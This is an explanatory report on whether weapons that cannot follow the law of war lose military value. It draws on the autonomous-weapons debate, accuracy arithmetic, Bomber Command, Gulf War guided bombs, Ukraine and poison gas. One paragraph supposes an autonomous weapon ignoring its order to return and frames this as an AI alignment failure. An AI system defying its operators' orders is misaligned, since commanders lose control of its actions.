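# Does a weapon that cannot follow the law of war lose military value?

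## The claim, the rules and how to test it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) takes this definition from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. Read loosely, the definition covers older devices such as landmines, which explode without anyone deciding at that moment to fire, though they can detect little more than pressure or movement. The nearest modern examples in 2014 were defensive systems such as the American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles while human operators watch and can override them.

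In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published the first major civil society report on autonomous weapons and called for a ban. They based much of their case on the law of war, the international rules on how wars may be fought, also called international humanitarian law. They argued that machines would struggle to tell fighters from civilians. In May 2014 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms, met in Geneva for the first of several informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons.

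The question of whether a weapon that cannot follow the law of war loses military value underlies that debate and is older than robots. Military value here means what a weapon adds to its user's chance of winning, minus its drawbacks for the user. If unlawful weapons are also bad weapons, armed forces have a selfish reason to avoid them and there is less need for a treaty. If they are not, something other than self-interest has to restrain their use.

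### Blanchard's argument

Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, gave the clearest statement of the optimistic answer in *Autonomous Weapons*, a short article published on the legal site Lawfare in February 2014. Blanchard (2014) disputed one argument for a ban, that states would race to field robots even if the robots could not comply with the law. He thought the argument was powerful but had one fatal flaw, which was that a robot that cannot meet the legal norms "is unlikely to have a military advantage on the battlefield."

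The law requires someone to judge before every attack whether the target is a military one, whether the strike will harm civilians, and whether the value of the target justifies that harm. Blanchard agreed with the campaigners that no robot of the near future could make these judgements with any accuracy. But he argued that fighting well takes more judgement than fighting lawfully, because a force has to hit the most important targets in the right order. A computer that has trouble with the legal judgements will therefore do worse on the military ones. He added that it will be easy to fool, citing the decoys with which Serbia drew NATO's fire in the Kosovo air campaign. As evidence that soldiers agreed, he pointed out that no major power was rushing to build autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon had no "program of record" (an established acquisition programme) for one.

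*Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* (2014), first published on a Reuters blog, extends the same reasoning. It argues that military considerations will keep weapons under human control until machines can do well more than the law requires. By then, the machines may be better than people at sparing civilians, so a ban could lead to more deaths.

The argument's first step is weaker than it looks. It assumes that a machine must be able to target lawfully before it can target usefully, which is only partly true. Some of what the law demands has little to do with winning, such as the ban on attacking soldiers who are surrendering or unconscious from wounds. A machine that recognised every enemy tank and ranked them perfectly by importance, but could not recognise a crew climbing out with their hands up, would fail to meet the law's requirements and still be a formidable weapon. Blanchard's step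 is sound when a machine fails because it cannot identify objects reliably, for example when it cannot tell a tank from a bus, but it does not cover a machine that can do this well and lacks only the judgements that protect people.

The Kosovo example also gives Blanchard's argument limited support, because the decoys fooled human crews. Machines may well fall for decoys more often, or all in the same way at once, but the article offers no comparison. Blanchard himself gives a simpler reason why the Pentagon had no programme in 2014, which is that the technology did not work yet. What armed forces did once it began to work is a better test of the forecast.

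### The prediction of a race

The passage that Blanchard quoted comes from a question-and-answer document by Human Rights Watch (2013). The organisation warns that once one nation has autonomous weapons, its rivals may think they need them too, to avoid falling behind in a "robotic arms race." It says the weapons are tempting because they could react faster than people, keep soldiers off the battlefield and operate unaffected by hunger or fear. It adds that once states had invested in the weapons and deployed them, many would be reluctant to give them up, especially if their competitors had them too.

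Human Rights Watch still held this view after Blanchard's article appeared. Its *Shaking the Foundations* (May 2014) warned that without a ban, states might deploy models before anyone had perfected their artificial intelligence. *Making the Case* (2016) gives the fullest version, arguing that an arms race would itself lower quality because states trying to keep up with their enemies would have an incentive to use "substandard" weapons with untested or outdated features. It also quotes an open letter in which more than 3,000 experts in AI and robotics predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow," cheap, ubiquitous and mass-produced.

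The two sides agree on the facts more than their tone suggests. Both doubted that the machines could comply with the law of war, and Human Rights Watch concedes that a weapon deployed too early might do great harm to "even friendly forces", which supports Blanchard's argument. They disagree on two points.

One question is what counts as an advantage. Blanchard's argument is only about judgement, but Human Rights Watch lists other advantages claimed by the weapons' defenders, including speed, low cost, large numbers and the ability to keep working after the enemy has cut the communication link. A commander might accept worse judgement in exchange for these. Human Rights Watch somewhat weakens its own case by adding that remotely controlled weapons could provide many of the same benefits, because there would then be little incentive to adopt full autonomy.

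The other question is what drives an arms race. Human Rights Watch speaks of technology that is "potentially advantageous", and fear of a rival can lead a state to buy a weapon whether or not it is useful. So it could be true both that the weapon has no military value and that states will race to build it.

### What the law requires

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which looks after this branch of law, publishes the treaty as the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

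Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. An object counts as military only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. If there is doubt, a person counts as a civilian and a house or school counts as a civilian object.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The treaty fixes no ratio. Human Rights Watch says the usual standard is what a reasonable military commander would have done, so it doubts that a programmer could write the rule in advance.

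The law also requires precautions. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they can. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that flies on with no link to its operator, because nobody can then cancel the attack.

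The rule of distinction partly supports Blanchard's claim. The legal definition of a military object includes military advantage, so a shot at something that offers none is both unlawful and wasted. The rule of proportionality counts against the claim. It restricts only attacks that would bring some advantage, because otherwise there is nothing to weigh the harm against. A weapon that ignored proportionality would therefore carry out some attacks that a law-abiding rival would forgo and that help its user, at least in the short run.

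States adopted the article on protecting civilians by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* reports that France voted against it because the paragraph on indiscriminate attacks was so complex that it would "seriously hamper the conduct of defensive military operations". France later ratified the treaty without a reservation on that point. The ICRC now regards the treaty's definition of indiscriminate attacks as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

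Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, but Anderson and colleagues, who include former officials of both countries, report that both have long run similar reviews. Critics of a ban have argued that an unlawful robot would fail its review. Human Rights Watch answered in 2016 that fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process, and that no state was known to have stopped a weapon because it failed one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because states don't have to publish their reviews and a rejected weapon may leave no public record. Still, nobody can show that legal review has kept unlawful weapons out of arsenals. If something has, military self-interest is one possible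 explanation, so Blanchard's claim is worth testing.

### Weapons that cannot comply and weapons that armies misuse

An indiscriminate weapon is one that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Germ weapons are the standard example. An army might release a disease over an enemy base, but the disease then spreads among soldiers and civilians alike.

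Indiscriminate use occurs when a force could use a weapon lawfully but fires it without distinguishing military targets from civilians. Just Security's *The Prohibition on Indiscriminate Attacks* uses the Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq launched at Israel in 1991 as its model case. Iraq could have directed them at military objects but fired them blindly towards cities.

Lawyers distinguish an unlawful weapon from an unlawful use of a weapon because almost any weapon can be misused. Anderson and colleagues quote the jurist Yoram Dinstein, who says that indiscriminate use in one engagement does not leave the weapon itself with "an indelible imprint of illegality". Lawyers instead judge a weapon by how it behaves in the uses its makers designed it for. By that standard, very few weapons are unlawful in themselves, and autonomy alone does not make a weapon one of them.

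For many weapons, whether they "cannot comply" depends on where the user means to fire them. Many of the artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers now in service are inaccurate, above all with unguided ammunition, and ICRC (2020) warns that this makes them difficult to direct at a specific military target in populated areas. The same launcher may be lawful against a military column in open country. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians poses no legal problem in a stretch of sea where there are none, and it may be very useful there.

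Defenders of autonomous weapons often rely on examples set in such empty places. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) replies that weapons do not stay in them. It gives the example of cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives). Before the 2008 treaty against these munitions, their defenders also spoke of targets alone in a desert, but armies went on to use them widely in populated areas.

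Blanchard's claim is about weapons that cannot follow the law of war, so cases of misuse cannot test it directly. The user of a Scud could have aimed at something military. Such cases are still informative, because a force that could have spared civilians but decided not to presumably expected to gain from the harm, or at least not to suffer for it.

### Military value as a sum

A simple formula helps to keep the different effects apart. It is this report's own device and comes from none of the works named above:

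V = B − L − sH − C

V is the weapon's military value to its user. B is its effect on the enemy. L is the harm it does to the user's own forces and freedom of action, for instance by blocking ground the user will need later. H is the harm to civilians, and s is the share of that harm that ends up hurting the user, for instance by angering allies or bringing the enemy new recruits. If the harm to civilians helps the user, s is negative. C is the money and time the weapon takes. All the terms have to be in the same unit, and since nobody has such a unit, the formula is useful only for reasoning about signs and directions. It is also not a moral measure, because harm to civilians is just as bad when s is zero.

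Blanchard asks whether an unlawful robot would have an advantage over weapons that humans still control, so what matters is the difference between two weapons. Write Δ for the lawbreaking weapon's figure minus the law-abiding weapon's figure, and let s be the same for both:

ΔV = ΔB − ΔL − sΔH − ΔC

The lawbreaking weapon harms more civilians, so ΔH is positive. The defect that makes it break the law may also lower B, because it wastes fire on decoys, or raise L, because it hits friendly troops. In that case, if the two weapons cost the same and s is not negative, ΔV is negative and Blanchard is right. If B, L and C are the same for both weapons, ΔV = −sΔH and the answer depends on s. When s is positive, some of the harm returns to the user, and the lawbreaking weapon is worth less to them. When s is zero, the user has no military reason to prefer the lawful weapon, and when s is negative,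 they have a reason to prefer the lawbreaking one.

Some invented numbers show how this plays out.

| Weapon | B | L | H | C | V at s = 0.5 | V at s = 0 | V at s = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the law | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Breaks it and is easily fooled | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | −2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Breaks it, equally effective | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Breaks it, less effective, much cheaper | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

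Blanchard had the easily fooled weapon in mind, and it does worse than the lawful weapon in every column, even where harm to civilians helps the user. The cheap weapon is the more troubling case. It does less to the enemy than the lawful weapon, as Blanchard would expect, but it has the higher value when less than an eighth of the civilian harm returns to its user. A low price can outweigh a loss of effect, and so can a strongly negative s. The claim holds without further conditions only when neither the saving in price nor the gain from harming civilians is large enough to make up for what the weapon loses in B and L.

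Several points from the dispute are claims about particular terms. Blanchard's decoys concern B, as do the speed and numbers that attract buyers. Keeping soldiers out of danger concerns L. Human Rights Watch says that the lack of accountability could drive some militaries to acquire autonomous weapons. This in effect predicts a lower s, since harm that nobody answers for is less likely to come back on the user. Its warning that autocrats could turn such weapons on their own people describes a user for whom s is negative.

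The formula leaves out how rivals respond. Human Rights Watch expects any advantage to be short-lived once the technology spreads, and every state to end up worse off. That can happen even if V is positive for each buyer at the time of purchase.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the claim would be a force that was free to use an indiscriminate weapon but abandoned it because it did not work or harmed the force's own side. Trials or combat records showing that the same improvement made a weapon more effective against the enemy and spared civilians would also support it. A force would count against the claim if it knew its weapon could not discriminate, had an affordable alternative that discriminated better, and still chose the indiscriminate one and gained by it. A state that gave up such a weapon and took it up again in a hard war would be especially strong evidence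 against the claim, because it would have learned what it lost by doing without the weapon.

A state's decision to adopt or abandon a weapon is, on its own, poor evidence of the weapon's military value. States buy bad weapons out of fear or habit, and they give up useful ones under political pressure. A ban may show only that the weapon was already weak, since states most easily give up the weapons they value least. So the reasons for the decision and the weapon's results in the field matter as much as the decision itself. Nearly all of the historical record concerns mines, gas, submarines and bombers, none of which chose among targets the way an autonomous weapon would. That record can show how armies treat weapons that discriminate badly, but it is weaker evidence of how badly a given autonomous weapon will discriminate.

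Breaking the law is also different from disobeying the operator, and much of the worry about military AI concerns disobedience. In AI safety, an alignment failure is an AI system acting against what its makers or operators intend or against the limits set for it. Breaking the law is also disobedience only when the operator wants the law followed, so a weapon that bombs a market on its commander's orders breaks the law while obeying. A weapon that ignores an order to return and sinks an enemy warship has disobeyed, but it may not have broken the law of war.

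Disobedience and unlawfulness also differ in who suffers. A commander who cannot rely on a weapon is less effective against the enemy and puts friendly troops at risk, so disobedience tends to lower B and raise L whatever the commander thinks of the law. Armed forces therefore have their own reason to drop disobedient weapons. Unlawful harm falls first on civilians and affects the user only to the extent captured by s. Some users even find an unlawful weapon attractive because it obeys. Human Rights Watch points out that hardened troops may eventually refuse to fire on their own people. A ruler with obedient machines would not have to fear that.

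## Accuracy: where the law and effectiveness agree

The best argument for Blanchard's claim, and a simpler one than his own, is that inaccuracy both raises the harm to civilians (H) and lowers the effect on the enemy (B). A bomb that lands on a house instead of the bridge beside it kills the people in the house and leaves the bridge standing. Even a commander who doesn't care about those people therefore has a military reason to want an accurate bomb.

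### The arithmetic of missing

Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a set of teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives a standard formula for the chance that one shot destroys a small target:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

P is the chance that one shot destroys the target. R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. CEP is the circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the shots land. If R equals CEP, P is one half, because half the shots land close enough to destroy the target.

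The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that the explosion always destroys a target within R and never one beyond it, and that shots scatter in a bell curve centered on the target, equally in every direction. Washburn notes that people often apply the formula where these assumptions are only roughly true, for instance where shots spread much further along the line of fire than across it.

If each shot's error is independent, the chance of destroying the target with n shots is 1 − 0.5^(n(R/CEP)²). For a 90 per cent chance, n(R/CEP)² must be at least 3.32, because 0.5^3.32 is about 0.1. The number of shots needed is therefore 3.32 × (CEP/R)², rounded up.

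| Lethal radius R | CEP | Chance per round | Rounds for a 90% chance | Summed lethal area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 100 m | 0.7% | 333 | 104,600 m² |
| 10 m | 10 m | 50% | 4 | 1,260 m² |
| 100 m | 100 m | 50% | 4 | 125,700 m² |

Making the small round ten times as accurate cuts the number needed from 333 to 4. The user saves 329 rounds and the guns or flights that would have delivered them, so they benefit even at s = 0, when none of the civilian harm comes back to them. Greater accuracy also endangers fewer civilians. If there is one person on every 1,000 square metres around the target, the summed lethal area of the inaccurate rounds would cover about 105 people (fewer in practice, since the explosions overlap), and that of the accurate rounds about one.

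In the third row of the table, the CEP stays at 100 metres and a round with ten times the lethal radius also does the job in four shots, but across a hundred times the area. Before rounding up to whole rounds, the summed lethal area is 3.32 × π × CEP², which does not depend on the lethal radius R. A bigger blast therefore reduces the number of rounds needed but not the total area they devastate. A user can get results with either a bigger blast or better accuracy, but only better accuracy reduces that area and so helps civilians.

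The destructive way takes far more explosive, at least with conventional weapons. Washburn explains that the lethal radius of a weapon that kills by blast pressure grows with the cube root of its energy. Ten times the radius takes a thousand times the explosive, so the four big rounds would need as much explosive as 4,000 small ones.

Nuclear weapons made it practical to deliver that much energy, but their accuracy still mattered. Washburn describes a measure of an arsenal's potency against single hardened targets. On this measure, doubling the yield of every weapon makes the arsenal 1.6 times as potent, while halving every CEP makes it four times as potent. A one-megaton weapon with a CEP of a quarter of a nautical mile has a 49 per cent chance of destroying a target built to withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch. If the CEP is one nautical mile, it takes sixteen such weapons to reach the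 same chance. A 1974 estimate put the American arsenal at 22,000 on this measure and the Soviet one at 4,000, although the Soviet arsenal had the larger total lethal area. The American arsenal was better against missile silos, but the Soviet Union's inaccuracy made little difference against cities, which are large and not hardened.

### Bomber Command learns where its bombs fell

Britain's Bomber Command learned early in the Second World War how much inaccuracy could weaken its attacks. It had prepared to bomb individual factories and power stations, but its losses by day were so heavy that it switched to night raids, when crews could barely find their targets. According to *The Making of Bombing Strategy*, part of the British official history, a January 1941 plan to destroy Germany's synthetic oil plants assumed that half the bombers would find the target and that the aiming error on moonlit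 nights would be no more than 300 yards. On those assumptions, 3,400 flights would be enough. The history also reports that photographs taken on Christmas Eve 1940 had already shown two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen without major damage, after nearly 300 aircraft had supposedly attacked them with 262 tons of high explosive and other bombs.

In April 1941 the Air Staff raised its estimate of the bombing error to 1,000 yards, or 600 in the best conditions. The number of bombs needed grows with the square of the error, so an increase from 300 to 1,000 yards multiplies that number by eleven. Even if everything else in the oil plan had been right, it would have needed some 38,000 flights.

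An investigation in August made the problem famous. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had David Bensusan Butt of the War Cabinet secretariat examine 633 photographs that night bombers had taken in June and July. Butt concluded that only a third of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target had come within five miles of it. The share was two-thirds over the French ports, one-tenth over the Ruhr, and one-fifteenth on moonless nights. Of all the aircraft that set out, about one in five came that close. Five miles is a generous test, since a circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles, much of it open country. If the errors had followed a bell curve, a third within five miles would mean a CEP of about six and a half miles.

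Senior officers objected. One said that the weather had been unusually bad and that a tenth of the flights was too small a sample. He also suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, though Arthur Harris, who later led Bomber Command, thought they gave them to the best. Butt admitted that crews had taken nearly half the photographs at some moment other than the bombing. The historian Richard Overy, writing in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 55* (2013), agrees that the method was flawed. But he reports that Bomber Command's own research unit surveyed the three months from July and found only 15 per cent of bombs within five miles of the target, so Butt may well have overestimated the crews' accuracy.

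Bomber Command responded partly as Blanchard would predict. The head of the air force, Charles Portal, called night bombing perhaps the greatest operational problem of the moment, and scientists went to work on navigation. From spring 1942 crews had Gee, a radio aid that roughly doubled the number of aircraft reaching the target area but was still far too imprecise for hitting a factory. According to *The Offensive at Risk*, from Canada's official history of its air force, even a good fix placed an aircraft only within a diamond three to four miles long. When 69 aircraft bombed Cologne by Gee alone in April 1942, some bombs fell ten miles away.

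The other part of the answer was to choose bigger targets. Portal wrote in July 1941 that the best economic target was "not worth pursuing if it is not tactically attainable". If R now stands for the radius of the target area and the CEP is 1,000 yards, the formula gives a bomb a 6 per cent chance of landing inside a factory site 300 yards in radius and a 94 per cent chance of landing inside a town 2,000 yards in radius.

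Lord Trenchard, the air force's former chief, argued in May 1941 that 99 per cent of bombs would fall in the sea if bombers attacked ships, and would kill or disturb friends if they attacked occupied countries. If they attacked German cities, he said, that 99 per cent would help to destroy German morale. He was counting harm to civilians, previously a by-product of bad aim, as part of B. By that reckoning an inaccurate bomber was hardly a defective weapon, though whether the harm did break morale is a separate question.

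The directive of 9 July 1941 followed this logic. On moonlit nights the bombers were to attack railway centres in the Ruhr, which the Air Staff chose partly because bombs that missed would fall on industrial districts. On other nights they were to attack whole cities.

Historians have often said that the Butt Report caused the change to area bombing. Overy points out that the July directive came nearly six weeks before the report. He traces the change to what British officials learned from Germany's bombing of Britain, above all about fire. They divided German cities into zones by population density, meant the bombs for the densest housing, and ranked the industrial quarters on the outskirts last. Overy is right about the dates, but inaccuracy still contributed to the change. The Air Staff had already moved towards larger targets because of its own estimates in April, and Overy himself says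 the new strategy reflected the realisation that no bombing could be entirely accurate.

The early raids showed that this approach could cause great destruction without achieving its military purpose. Harris chose Lübeck in March 1942 because it was easy to find, poorly defended and full of old timbered houses. The raid destroyed 1,425 buildings and badly damaged 1,976 more, and over 90 per cent of them were homes. Four raids on Rostock in April destroyed 70 per cent of the old town. They also hit the Heinkel aircraft works, which was back at full production within three days.

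This case is awkward for Blanchard's claim. Bomber Command discovered that its bombers could not hit what the law would later call military objects, and the Air Staff responded by seeking a larger force of 4,000 heavy bombers. Inaccuracy did lower the bombers' value, as the formula implies, and this was partly why ministers hesitated to pay for so large a force. But Britain had few other ways to strike Germany in 1941, so even inaccurate bombers were worth having.

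### Guided bombs and their auditors

By the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft could steer a bomb onto a spot of laser light. Kaszuba (1997), in *Military Technology*, repeated the popular comparison that a target that had taken about 4,500 bomber flights and 9,000 bombs in the Second World War now took one flight by an F-117 stealth aircraft and one bomb. If that were generally true, the case for accuracy would be overwhelming.

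The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, checked such claims against the records of the war. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) is the public summary, and its *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) includes most of the detail that was once secret. GAO found that one bomb per target was not the general rule. Fully destroyed targets had received an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones, though many of these targets had more than one aim point. GAO therefore looked at 20 targets with a single aim point each, such as bridges and bunkers, and at the most advanced laser-guided bombs. Aircraft dropped at least two of these bombs on every target, and four on average.

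Some of those extra bombs had hit their targets. The formula assumes that one hit is enough, and against thick concrete it often wasn't. Better aim also saves ammunition only if commanders can tell when to stop. They lacked timely reports of damage, so they sent aircraft back to targets that needed no more bombs. One bunker at Tallil airfield took at least seven bombs, although video showed that the third and fourth had done the required damage.

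The F-117's reported hit rate was 80 per cent. GAO found that nearly a third of the claimed hits either lacked supporting video or conflicted with other records, and put the true rate at 55 to 80 per cent of the bombs dropped. Cloud, technical faults and other problems often kept pilots from dropping a bomb, and counting those failures lowered the rate to 41 to 60 per cent. The auditors still called this highly effective, and the F-117 was far more accurate than the bombers of 1941.

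The auditors also questioned the price of guided weapons, which made up 8 per cent of the tonnage and 84 per cent of the cost, so they cost about 60 times as much per ton as unguided ones. In the worked example, a guided round that replaces 83 unguided ones would be good value at 60 times the price. But if the unguided rounds had a CEP of 30 metres instead of 100, 30 of them would do the work of four guided ones, and a guided round would be worth at most seven and a half times as much as an unguided one, leaving aside the cost of aircraft and crews.

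GAO concluded that cheaper unguided bombs had sometimes done as well as guided ones or better, and advised the Pentagon to reconsider how many guided weapons it was buying. One of its comparisons offers limited support. Of 34 targets that F-16s attacked with only large unguided bombs, 53 per cent were fully destroyed, the same share as for all the strategic targets the auditors rated. But the targets differed, and the comparison does not count the bombs used on each one. For most targets, nobody could tell which weapon had done the damage.

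The air force's supporters were furious, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* opened by saying it was "difficult to imagine worse military advice". The Pentagon partly agreed with the auditors' recommendations and said that better guided weapons and further studies would deal with the faults. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as implemented, after the Pentagon promised a follow-up study and an office to coordinate weapon requirements.

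The armed forces' purchases are better evidence than the quarrel. By 1996 they had bought or were buying more than 300,000 guided weapons of 33 types, for over $58 billion. The air force planned to raise the share of targets reserved for guided weapons alone, in a future war with Iraq, from 19 per cent in 1995 to nearly 43 per cent in 2002. The law was not forcing them to do this. Kaszuba, himself an air force officer, argued that even a state with guided bombs has no legal duty to use them. The forces bought guided weapons mainly for their own benefit. In 1991 pilots had dropped their bombs from medium and high altitude to stay clear of Iraqi guns, and from there unguided bombs scattered widely. Guidance let pilots stay high and still hit their targets. In the terms of the sum, it raised B and lowered L, the user's own losses, and it also benefited the civilians below.

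The war in Ukraine has shown that an enemy can make an accurate weapon inaccurate. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the rate was 6 per cent, because Russia had learned to jam the satellite signal. To have a 90 per cent chance of a hit, an army would need to fire 38 shells at the lower rate, compared with two at the higher one. It may then do better with ordinary shells, which cost far less and don't depend on a signal.

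Cheap guidance has done better than expensive guidance in Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's video-steered drones failed to reach their targets, but even at those rates, launching five to eleven gives a 90 per cent chance that at least one arrives. An army with such drones has less reason to fire hundreds of shells at one vehicle, whether or not it cares about the law.

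### Hitting the aim point and choosing it

CEP measures how far shots fall from the aim point, but not whether the aim point was right. Washburn treats part of this problem as bias, an error that all the shots share, for instance because the gunner has the target's location wrong. The shots then land in a tight group in the wrong place, and firing more at the same spot helps very little. The best answer is to spread them on purpose. In Washburn's example, four precise weapons each have a lethal radius of 7.5 metres, and the uncertainty about the target's location is the same size. Aimed at the corners of a square nearly 12 metres across, the weapons destroy the target 80 per cent of the time. If all four are aimed at the most likely spot, they destroy it a little under half the time. So a force with precise weapons and poor information has a military reason to scatter its fire.

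A wrongly identified target is worse, because the pattern of shots cannot be used to correct it. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and three people died. The bombs hit the intended building, but the CIA had misidentified it as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that officers had used an unsound method to locate the headquarters and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes did not show the embassy at its current site. A less accurate bomb might have missed. The United States got no military benefit from the strike, and it paid China $28 million for the building and the victims and their families $4.5 million, so in this case the user also bore some of the harm.

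Decoys exploit the same weakness. In May 1942 almost all the bombs from a British raid on Mannheim fell on burning forest and possibly on decoy fires, though many crews reported recognising the town and its river. In the Gulf, pilots told GAO that they could not always tell a tank from a truck, or a live target from a wreck. In 1999 the Serbian forces that Blanchard cited set out dummy tanks and guns to deceive NATO's aircraft. NATO announced after the war that it had hit 93 tanks, but *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that an unpublished US Air Force survey had found only 14 destroyed. It is unclear how much of that gap the decoys explain, because pilots also reported some hits twice and the Serbs may have towed wrecks away.

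Bombing a dummy tank in an empty field wastes a bomb, but it harms no civilians and breaks no law. Mistaking a tractor for a tank does matter legally. NATO pilots made that mistake near Djakovica in April 1999, when they bombed a column of refugees and killed about seventy people. Both mistakes can come from the same poor view of the ground, as Blanchard assumes, and a sensor that prevented one would often prevent the other. Better AI target recognition would help prevent such mistakes, which a smaller CEP cannot do.

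But a user who cannot improve the sensor still has to decide how sure to be before firing, and here the law requires more certainty than self-interest does. Suppose that a bomb costs 1 unit and always hits, and that destroying a tank is worth 20. If harming civilians has no consequences for the user, the user gains on average by firing whenever the chance that the object is a tank exceeds 5 per cent, even if it is much more likely to be a tractor. If each mistaken strike lost the user support worth 5 units, the threshold would rise to 24 per cent, still far below what would satisfy a rule that people must be treated as civilians when in doubt.

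Greater accuracy strengthens the incentive to bomb doubtful targets. At the same price, a bomb that never misses is worth dropping when the chance that the target is a real tank exceeds 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a bomb that hits half the time. A cheaper bomb lowers the threshold further.

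## Poison gas and germ weapons: harm that reaches the user

Gas and germs can hurt the force that uses them, whereas a bomb that misses is wasted but rarely hurts the force that dropped it. Gas drifts, poisoned ground stays poisoned, and infected people travel, so the harm can reach the user's own soldiers as easily as civilians. Nobody can reliably confine these effects, which makes the weapons hard to use lawfully and raises both H and L. If L were always high, armies would have a selfish reason to avoid gas and germs, and Blanchard would be right about a whole class of unlawful weapons.

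### How gas comes back

Germany made the first large gas attack at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915. German troops waited weeks for the wind to turn, then opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let it blow over the French lines. At Loos that September, the British released chlorine in light, shifting wind and injured more than 2,000 of their own men, though few died. Gas shells solved part of the problem because they burst well beyond the user's trenches, but the user still depended on the weather. In American Heritage's *Poison Gas*, a reader who had attended a US Navy chemical warfare school in 1958 recalled that such weapons need fairly clear skies and almost no wind.

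Some gases also outlast the battle. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917, is an oily liquid that blisters the skin and lungs. It can make ground dangerous for days, or for weeks in cold weather, so an army that fires it into a trench cannot safely occupy that trench afterward. In the spring offensives of 1918, German gunners therefore fired short-lived gases at the places their infantry was about to attack, and kept mustard for the flanks and for strongpoints the infantry planned to bypass. This kept L down, but it worked only where the planners knew in advance which ground they would need. A retreating army has less difficulty. It can leave mustard behind much as it leaves mines, though both also hamper anyone who has to come back that way.

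Protective gear hampers the soldiers who wear it. A mask narrows the view, muffles speech and makes breathing harder, and a full protective suit traps so much heat that a soldier can work in it only for short spells. Once one side uses gas, both sides have to wear this gear, and it usually hampers the attackers more because they have to run and carry loads. Masks also change who gets hurt, because armies can issue them and drill their soldiers, while most civilians have none. Better protection therefore lowers B and leaves H unchanged.

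### The First World War record

The great powers all had small stocks of chemical weapons in 1914, although most had promised at The Hague in 1899 not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gases. None made important use of them in the first year of the war. *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, attributes part of this reluctance to the weapons' military drawbacks rather than to law or morals.

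The stalemate and the low cost of gas changed their minds. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, wanted a weapon that would not overtax German industry. The developer of a British gas launcher calculated that mass production would cut the cost of killing a German to sixteen shillings. NDU Press (2020), which recounts both examples, concludes that events disproved the argument that gas would win the war but did little to stop spending on it.

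The armies of the First World War used 3,870 tons of gas in 1915 and 65,160 tons in 1918. Over the whole war they used about 124,000 tons, most of it in some 66 million artillery shells. The gas affected more than a million soldiers. On the Western Front, according to Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas*, it caused half a million casualties, including 25,000 deaths. A common estimate for all fronts is about 90,000 deaths, but the Russian figures behind it are unreliable.

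These totals allow a rough comparison by weight. Ninety thousand deaths is about 0.7 for each ton of gas. The armies also used about two million tons of high explosive, which at the same rate would have killed about 1.5 million people. Artillery killed several million, so even on the high estimate gas killed fewer people per ton. Gas compares better when the wounded are included. A million gas casualties is about eight per ton, and high explosive would have had to kill or wound 16 million people to match that rate. Artillery's real toll was roughly that high, but the counts are too poor to show which weapon caused more casualties per ton.

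Gas was most effective when it was new. At Ypres it opened a gap miles wide in the French line, and its success so surprised the Germans that they could not fully exploit it. As masks improved, gas came to be used mainly in support of other weapons. Gunners fire more slowly in masks, so armies used gas shells to hold down enemy batteries for a few hours while their own infantry attacked. This was a modest gain in B, and the enemy could use gas the same way.

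### Why armies held back in the Second World War

The main European powers all had gas in the Second World War, but none made significant use of it on the battlefield. Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps, so a general moral objection to gas cannot explain its restraint at the front. This counts against an explanation described in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on a history blog, whose author learned at school that the nations decided after 1918 that gas was too horrible and enforced a moral taboo.

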